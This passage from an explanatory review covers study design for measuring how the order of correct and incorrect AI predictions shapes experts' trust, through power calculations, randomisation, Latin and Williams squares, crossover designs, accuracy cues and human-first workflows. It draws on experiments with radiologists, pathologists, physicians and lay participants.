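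Pesenti and colleagues' model had random intercepts for people and images but no random slopes, so the p-value for their small order effect on difficult images may be too low. The missing slopes probably don't explain the effect, though, because a simple comparison using one average per person still gives a t of about 3.8, if the published standard deviations describe differences between people.

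Rosbach and colleagues included a random effect for people in their statistical model but none for images, so their results are less certain to hold for tissue images other than the 20 they used.

### How many people are enough

The entomology experiment had about 27 people per group. A comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological experiment.

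| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 27 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 80% | 27 |
| 0.50 | 44% | 64 |
| 0.25 | 15% | About 250 |

With 27 people per group, the observed difference must be at least 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.25 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true difference.

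It is also difficult to show that order has not changed discrimination. With 27 people per group and 12 scored outputs each, the difference in d′ from the example would have a margin of error of at least ±0.4, so the data would be compatible with almost no change or a fairly large one.

For more complicated models, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They generate artificial data with an effect of a chosen size, analyse the data as planned, and repeat this many times to see how often the result is significant. Pesenti and colleagues found by simulation that they needed at least 330 people, judging 40 images each, for 82% power to detect a small-to-medium interaction among order, correctness and difficulty.

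That figure applies only to people's answers about the images, because the closing questionnaire produced one score per person, however many images each person saw. With 119 people in each of two orders, the questionnaire had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

### When experts are scarce

Showing each expert more images does little to reduce the number of experts needed to detect a change in willingness to agree with the AI. If 30% of the variation in single answers comes from stable differences between people, increasing the scored outputs per expert from 12 to 40 would reduce that number by only about 11%. Extra images help more with detecting the interaction between order and correctness, because a person's general willingness to agree cancels out when researchers compare their answers on correct outputs with their answers on incorrect ones.

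Manassi and colleagues could learn a lot from 13 radiologists because each made 255 judgements, nearly all of which could be compared with the previous case. But in an order experiment, each expert forms only one first impression.

Rosbach and colleagues had every professional work under every condition because experts are hard to recruit. An experiment on order could similarly show each expert two programs, one that starts well and one that starts badly. Half the experts would begin with the program that starts well. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 34 experts, instead of 128 split between two groups, if experts' opinions of the two programs correlate at 0.5.

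Experts' opinions of the first program may carry over to the second, as beliefs did between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. If about a third of the difference carried over, as in that experiment, and lasted throughout the second program, the study would underestimate the order effect by about a sixth and need nearly 50 experts. Researchers could check for this by analysing the first program separately, but the check would be weak with few experts.

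Researchers can also leave out the mixed group. With 60 experts, two groups of 30 can detect a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, while three groups of 20 can detect a difference of about 0.91 between any two. With only two groups, researchers can show that order matters but not whether a good start or a bad one is responsible. They could run all three orders with lay people on a task where errors are easy to see, and keep the experts for the main comparison.

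Adjusting for differences between experts that existed before the experiment can also reduce the number of participants needed. A measure that correlates at 0.5 with the outcome reduces it by a quarter. General attitudes to AI may predict judgements less well than that. In Choudhury and colleagues' model, intention to use AI had a standardised effect of only 0.24 on trust, which suggests a reduction of about 6%. A short test of how well each expert spots errors might be more useful.

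A study with only 20 or 30 experts can still contribute by publishing its estimate with a confidence interval, whether or not the result is significant. Several hospitals or museums could use the same materials and combine their data, which would be much more informative than several small studies with different tasks and questionnaires.

### Repeated questions about trust

Asking people during the series how much they trust the AI lets researchers follow how their opinion develops, but it may change the order effect. Regular ratings could increase recency, or they could strengthen primacy by committing people to an early opinion.

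Researchers have asked about trust at intervals ranging from every case to once per session, but none of the studies described here varied the interval at random. The studies also differ in too many other ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of the questions.

Choudhury and colleagues put the decision to accept or reject above the trust questions on each screen, so that people would act before reflecting on their trust. This could keep the questions from influencing the decision on the first case, but by the second case participants had already answered questions about trust and knew more were coming.

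Rating scales have limits too, because someone who has already given the highest rating can't show that another correct output has raised her trust further. In the same study, 21% of the trust scores were at one end of the scale.

For the reference design, the safest choice is to record only whether experts accept or reject each prediction during the series, and to ask about trust and perceived accuracy once, after the closing block. But those ratings will miss any effect that has faded by then.

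To test whether asking for regular ratings changes the order effect, researchers could ask a random half of both the correct-first and wrong-first groups for regular ratings, and the other half only for a final one. If regular ratings reduced the effect from 0.5 to 0.25 standard deviations, the study would need about 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Researchers could recruit that many lay participants online, but would struggle to find that many entomologists.

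## How can order effects be controlled in studies and reduced in use?

Most experiments on AI advice study something other than order, such as whether explanations help. Researchers then only need to keep a run of correct or incorrect predictions at the start from skewing the results, and randomizing the order does this fairly well. Reducing order effects among people who use an AI at work is much harder, because nobody can change the order of the predictions they have already seen. Several measures might help, but researchers have mostly tested them for other purposes.

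### Randomising the order

In full randomisation, each participant sees the same items in a different random order. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used it with 19 veterinary radiologists, who reviewed two series of 20 X-rays of dogs. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used it with 300 people recruited online, who judged 15 cases each.

With random ordering, early errors become about equally common in every condition over many participants, but some individuals still get an unusual start. Suppose 16 of 40 outputs are wrong. The first five contain two errors on average, but 7.3% of participants will see at least four errors there and 6.5% will see none. In a group of 28, that is about two people at each extreme. Spillner and colleagues' simulated AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 cases, so in the first five cases about 46 of their 300 participants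 probably saw no errors and about 23 probably saw at least three.

Chance differences in how many early errors people see should affect group averages less than ordinary differences between people do. Suppose each extra error among the first five of the 40 outputs lowers a person's final rating by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a large effect. With 28 people per group, chance differences in early errors would typically separate the two averages by about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.27 from ordinary differences between people.

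Randomisation protects a study much less if researchers shuffle the items once and show everyone the same sequence. The whole study then has a 14% chance of beginning with either no errors or at least four in the first five outputs, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce that chance. Full randomisation is also a poor basis for judging individuals, because a radiologist who accepts too much wrong advice may be careless by temperament or may have seen no AI errors early on.

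Constrained randomisation rules out extreme sequences. With 16 errors in 40 outputs, researchers can divide the series into eight blocks of five and put exactly two errors in each, in random positions. Every participant then sees two errors in the first five outputs. However, this makes the sequence partly predictable. A participant who worked out the rule would know, after two errors in a block, that the rest of the block was correct.

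Blocks of ten with four errors each are harder to predict, and for only about 5% of participants would the first five outputs contain either none or all four of the first block's errors. Researchers could also shuffle all the outputs together and reshuffle whenever the first five contain no errors or more than three, which discards about one shuffle in seven. In each case, they should randomly choose which photographs fill the positions, so that no photograph consistently appears at the start or end.

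If a study constrains randomisation so that everyone sees two errors in the first five predictions, researchers can't later use chance differences in early errors to study order. Under full randomisation, a study the size of Spillner and colleagues' would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations per early error.

### Practice and position

People usually get faster and more accurate over the first few items, so many studies begin with practice items that don't count. Rosbach and colleagues set aside three tissue images for training in their pathology experiment.

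However, practising with AI outputs also gives participants a first impression of the AI. Suppose they practise on five outputs and then see 40 more, of which 24 are correct. If all five practice outputs were correct, a reviewer who weights all 45 outputs equally would estimate the AI's accuracy at 30/47, or 0.64. If two of the five were wrong, the estimate would be 28/47, or 0.60. The difference would be larger for people who give early items extra weight. It is safer to have participants practise without the AI, or with AI errors at the same rate as in the main series.

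Researchers can also include position in the statistical model. For trust ratings, a simple version is

rating = β₀ + β₁ × condition + β₂ × position + person + item

where position is 1 for the first item, 2 for the second and so on. β₂ captures a steady drift from practice or tiredness, which makes the estimate of β₁ more precise. If people change quickly at first and slowly later, a straight line fits poorly, and the logarithm of position may work better.

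An image's position in the sequence doesn't show how many AI errors a reviewer has already seen. Two reviewers may both be at image 20, one after 12 errors and the other after 4. The statistical model can distinguish them only if it includes the number of earlier errors. This number should include every earlier error in the sequence, whether or not the reviewer noticed it. If an explanation helps people notice errors, adjusting for noticed errors would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

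Neither term can rescue a study in which every item has a fixed position, as in each of Choudhury and colleagues' two series.

### Comparing several systems

When each participant judges several AI systems, researchers usually set the order with a Latin square, in which every system appears once in each position. For systems A to D, the simplest square is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. But B comes directly after A in three of these four orders, so if participants compare each system with the previous one, they will mostly compare B with A.

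A Williams square, which E. J. Williams published in 1949, avoids this. For four systems, one version is:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

A quarter of the participants get each of the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these orders, every system appears once in each position and directly follows every other system exactly once. An odd number of systems generally needs two Latin squares to achieve the same balance.

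The square works well if each system affects only the judgement of the next one, but less well if a bad first system changes how people judge all the later ones. For example, people might normally rate A at 2 out of 7 and each of the others at 5, but anyone who starts with A might become suspicious and rate every later system one point lower.

| Order | First rating | Second rating | Third rating | Fourth rating |
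|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A, D | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C, D, B, A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| D, A, C, B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

B, C and D now average 4.75, so A appears 2.75 points worse than the others when the real gap is 3. If a bad start instead raised the later systems' ratings by one point because they looked better by contrast, the gap would appear to be 3.25.

The usual statistical correction doesn't solve this, because it estimates only the effect of the system that came immediately before. In the table, the ratings directly after A are 4, 5 and 5. The correction would estimate a mild effect of A on whatever follows it, but wouldn't show that the effect depends on A coming first and lasts to the end. The people in the first row might also look like harsh raters.

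Researchers can compare only the first system each person judged, which gives the correct gap of 3 here. But this uses only a quarter of the ratings and compares different people, so it needs a much larger sample. If researchers expect first impressions to last, they would usually do better to show each person only one system.

Rosbach and colleagues used a balanced square to order the ten tissue images in each set. The method suits this purpose better because the influence of one medical image on the next seems to fade within a few images, as the experiments on radiologists and skin lesions found. With 28 participants, though, they couldn't use the ten orders equally often.

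### Reading cases with and without AI

Radiology studies often test whether readers do better with AI than without it, and a common design has every reader interpret the same cases both ways. In a crossover design, half of the readers start with AI and half start without it. After a washout period of a few weeks, they read the cases again in the other condition.

| Readers | Session 1 | Session 2, after the washout |
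|---|---|---|
| First half | Without AI | With AI |
| Second half | With AI | Without AI |

The washout gives readers time to forget the images, and the crossover separates the effect of practice from the effect of the AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, where everyone worked without AI first, the average error fell by about 2.4 percentage points. If practice accounted for 1 point of that and the AI for 1.4, then in a crossover, the readers who started without AI would improve by 2.4 points between sessions. Those who started with AI would lose its help but gain from practice, so they would get worse by 0.4 points. Averaging 2.4 and 0.4 gives 1.4, the effect of the AI alone.

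This calculation assumes that practice helps both halves equally. Readers who start with AI may learn from it, for instance that they tend to overestimate tumour cells, and then do better without it. The crossover would then underestimate how much the AI helped. Having everyone start without AI avoids that problem, but any improvement could then come from practice, the AI or both.

A washout period does little to remove readers' first impressions of the AI, which can outlast their memories of particular images. This may not matter in a study of one AI, because each reader uses it in only one session, but it can matter if readers use two AI systems in turn.

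### Introductions, stated accuracy and updates

Outside experiments, chance determines the order in which people see correct and incorrect predictions. If 30 people start using a program that is right 80% of the time, about ten will see no errors in their first five outputs, and about eight will see at least two. They may disagree about the program for months without realising that, by chance, some of them saw more early errors than others.

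A prepared introduction could give everyone the same start. For this program, it might show ten typical outputs, eight correct and two wrong, with the errors marked. An unbiased reviewer with no other information would estimate the program's accuracy at 0.86 if the first five outputs were all correct, and at 0.57 if two of the five were wrong. If she had also seen the ten examples, her estimates would be 0.82 and 0.71, so less than half of the difference would remain.

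The examples should be typical, because the single-error experiments suggest that one severe mistake can lower trust far more than a minor one. They should also show where the program fails, since an entomologist can learn from examples, but not from a percentage, that it is good with beetles and poor with spiders. Showing all ten on one page would avoid creating a new order effect within the introduction.

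None of the experiments described so far tested whether such an introduction reduces the gap between correct-first and wrong-first orders. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since changing the number of errors among ten demonstrations changed people's bids only slightly.

A simpler approach is to tell people how accurate the AI is, which could reduce order effects if they then adjusted their opinion less after each output. In the earlier four-output example of primacy, halving all the weights would reduce the final gap between the two orders from 0.27 to 0.16. But this works only by making people less responsive to all evidence, including evidence that the stated accuracy is wrong. For example, an accuracy figure from a vendor's test on clean photographs may be too high for a museum's faded specimens.

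The best recent trial of stated accuracy combined it with another intervention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All the physicians evaluated six written patient cases and could consult recommendations generated by ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

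One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group shown the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

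This is good evidence that the package helped, but the trial can't show which part was responsible. The traffic light seems more likely, because it could flag the wrong recommendations, while the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases. The figure might still have helped by making physicians check everything more carefully. In real use, much would depend on how accurate the warnings were. If the other models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, a green light could make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

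Qazi and colleagues didn't vary whether the errors came early or late, so the trial doesn't show that either cue reduces order effects. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel describes an experiment in progress that tests one part of the package separately. Over repeated decisions, it varies accuracy warnings independently of whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own forecast. Suffel has not yet reported results.

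Telling people that an AI has been updated may also help them revise an old impression of it, but Pesenti and colleagues couldn't test this because they told every participant about the supposed update.

Telling users only that a new version is better could do harm. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how people learn from repeated feedback when they can trust an AI's answers, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose half of the photographs show beetles and half show spiders. A reviewer has learned to accept the program's beetle identifications without checking and to identify the spiders herself, which she does with 95% accuracy.

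| Version | Beetles | Spiders | Program alone | Reviewer and program together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 98% | 50% | 74% | 96.5% |
| New | 84% | 90% | 87% | 89.5% |

The program has improved by 13 points, but the reviewer's results have worsened by 7 because the new errors are among the beetles that she no longer checks. It would help to notify her that the new version makes more mistakes on beetles, and even more to include a few new examples of correct and wrong labels.

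### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Order can also vary within a single case. In an AI-first workflow, people see the AI's answer before they decide. In a human-first workflow, they commit to their own answer, then see the AI's and may change their mind. The human-first workflow is meant to make people less likely to accept a wrong AI answer, because they have already thought about the case themselves.

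Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with veterinary radiologists, who used a real AI tool to check each X-ray for 33 possible findings. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's predictions agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answer when the AI's prediction differed. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not take longer.

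Judging before seeing the AI's answers therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first did slightly better, because they followed it more often and it was more accurate than they were. The order made very little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal.

In the largest recent comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians each evaluated 12 images of skin conditions with predictions from real AI models. The lay people decided whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the researchers chose the images so that each lay participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses, and the AI was right on about 79% of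 their cases.

Everyone answered twice for each image. The human-first group answered alone and then with the AI. The AI-first group answered with the AI and then reconsidered after its output had disappeared. On the second answer, the two lay groups differed in accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 2.6 points. The two physician groups differed by about 2 points, but the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a difference of about 9.

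Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, seeing the AI's prediction first raised their share by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant after adjusting for other differences. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points, came when a language model explained the AI's prediction.

The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The study had eight groups of about 19 physicians, so 19 points corresponds to three or four people. It is also the largest difference among four comparisons. The measure is doubtful for the physicians too, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Given two cases of average difficulty, a physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a 78% chance of getting both wrong. If the AI had also got those cases wrong,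 she would usually be counted as deferential.

The low starting point also weakens the study's claim that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Their accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, but it had very little room to fall. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without AI, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more. It dropped by 21 points when the bad advice came with a language model's explanation.

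*Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's article about it, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The December 2025 preprint supports the more cautious conclusion that seeing the suggestion first may increase deference but made no clear difference to final accuracy.

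Spillner and colleagues found no benefit from judging before seeing the AI's prediction either. Their participants imagined working in a university support office and decided which students were at risk of dropping out, with predictions from a simulated AI that was right 73% of the time. Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct. Deciding alone first did not reduce over-reliance, and the researchers concluded that it had increased it in this task. Explanations raised trust only when participants decided first.

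Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count over-reliance. In a human-first study, researchers can leave out cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, but they can't identify those cases in an AI-first group.

Earlier results also conflict. According to Fogliato and colleagues, an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they judged first, while another experiment with lay participants found no difference in performance between the workflows. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also describes the effect of the workflow as not entirely clear. A human-first rule is probably worth considering where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one, but it isn't a general remedy.

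### How much weight experts give to the AI's number

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring on the AI by comparing each professional's estimates with and without its predictions. Their statistical model gave a weight of 0.55 to a person's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

These weights can change a clinical decision. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI predicts 40%, the weighted values add up to about 29% (ignoring the model's constant), so a sample she had rejected now passes.

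In 67 of 560 decisions, participants moved their estimates across the 25% threshold in line with the AI's advice. This corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 new errors, 7% of all decisions, as the rate of automation bias. The rate would be higher if calculated only over cases where the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong, since this error can occur only in those cases. Despite the new errors, the AI brought participants' estimates closer to the true percentage on average.

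A weight of 0.44 may not be a bias, since someone with two equally good and independent estimates should give each a weight of about half. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions whether the term fits when people are simply taking advice. Stronger evidence of a problem is that participants still moved towards the AI's prediction, though less, when it was worse than their own estimate.

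The design may also exaggerate the AI's influence. People had made their first estimates two weeks earlier and would have given somewhat different answers the second time even without AI. Because a second look at the tissue and a reasonably accurate AI both give new information about the true percentage, the new estimates would tend to move towards the AI's predictions even if people ignored them. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of this movement, and how many of the 38 bad changes, would have happened anyway.

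### Less reliance is not a corrected impression

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer and using warning lights both affect how people use the AI's answer to that one case. A first impression is an opinion of the whole system that carries over from case to case. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) explicitly separates these effects, modelling how an AI recommendation influences each decision and leaving out how earlier recommendations influence later ones.

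Suppose a correct-first group and a wrong-first group see the same mixed set of outputs at the end of an experiment. The table shows the share of those outputs each group might accept in four situations.

| Situation | Correct-first | Wrong-first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Own judgement first, impressions unchanged | 45% | 26% | 19 points |
| Own judgement first, impressions corrected | 35% | 35% | 0 |
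| Very strong warning, impressions unchanged | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

In the second row, reliance has fallen by about 15 points in both groups, but the effect of order is as strong as before. The workflow would look effective in a study that measured only average reliance. Correcting the experts' impressions of the AI would close the gap between the groups, as in the third row.

A smaller gap isn't always enough either. In the last row, people accept so few predictions that the groups can't differ by much, but their willingness to agree, measured by the criterion from signal detection theory, differs as much as in the first row. Researchers therefore need to check that the gap has closed on the criterion scale too.

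The second row also shows how a measure against over-reliance can hurt people who saw the AI make errors early on. The wrong-first group was already rejecting many correct outputs, and asking its members for their own judgement first makes them reject more. They need a reason to take the AI's later successes seriously.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's prediction could even strengthen a first impression of the AI. An entomologist who has just written "hoverfly" is more likely to notice when the program labels the insect a bee, so early errors may reduce her trust more. This is consistent with the pharmacist experiment, in which an AI error reduced trust most after people had judged for themselves. But someone who records her own answers and later learns the correct ones has a fair record of how often the program was right, and looking back at it could correct a mistaken impression.

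To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to vary both kinds of order in the same experiment. Some participants would see the errors early and others late, and half of each group would judge before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers would then test whether judging first changes the gap between the early-error and late-error groups. Detecting such a change takes far more participants than detecting a fall in average reliance.
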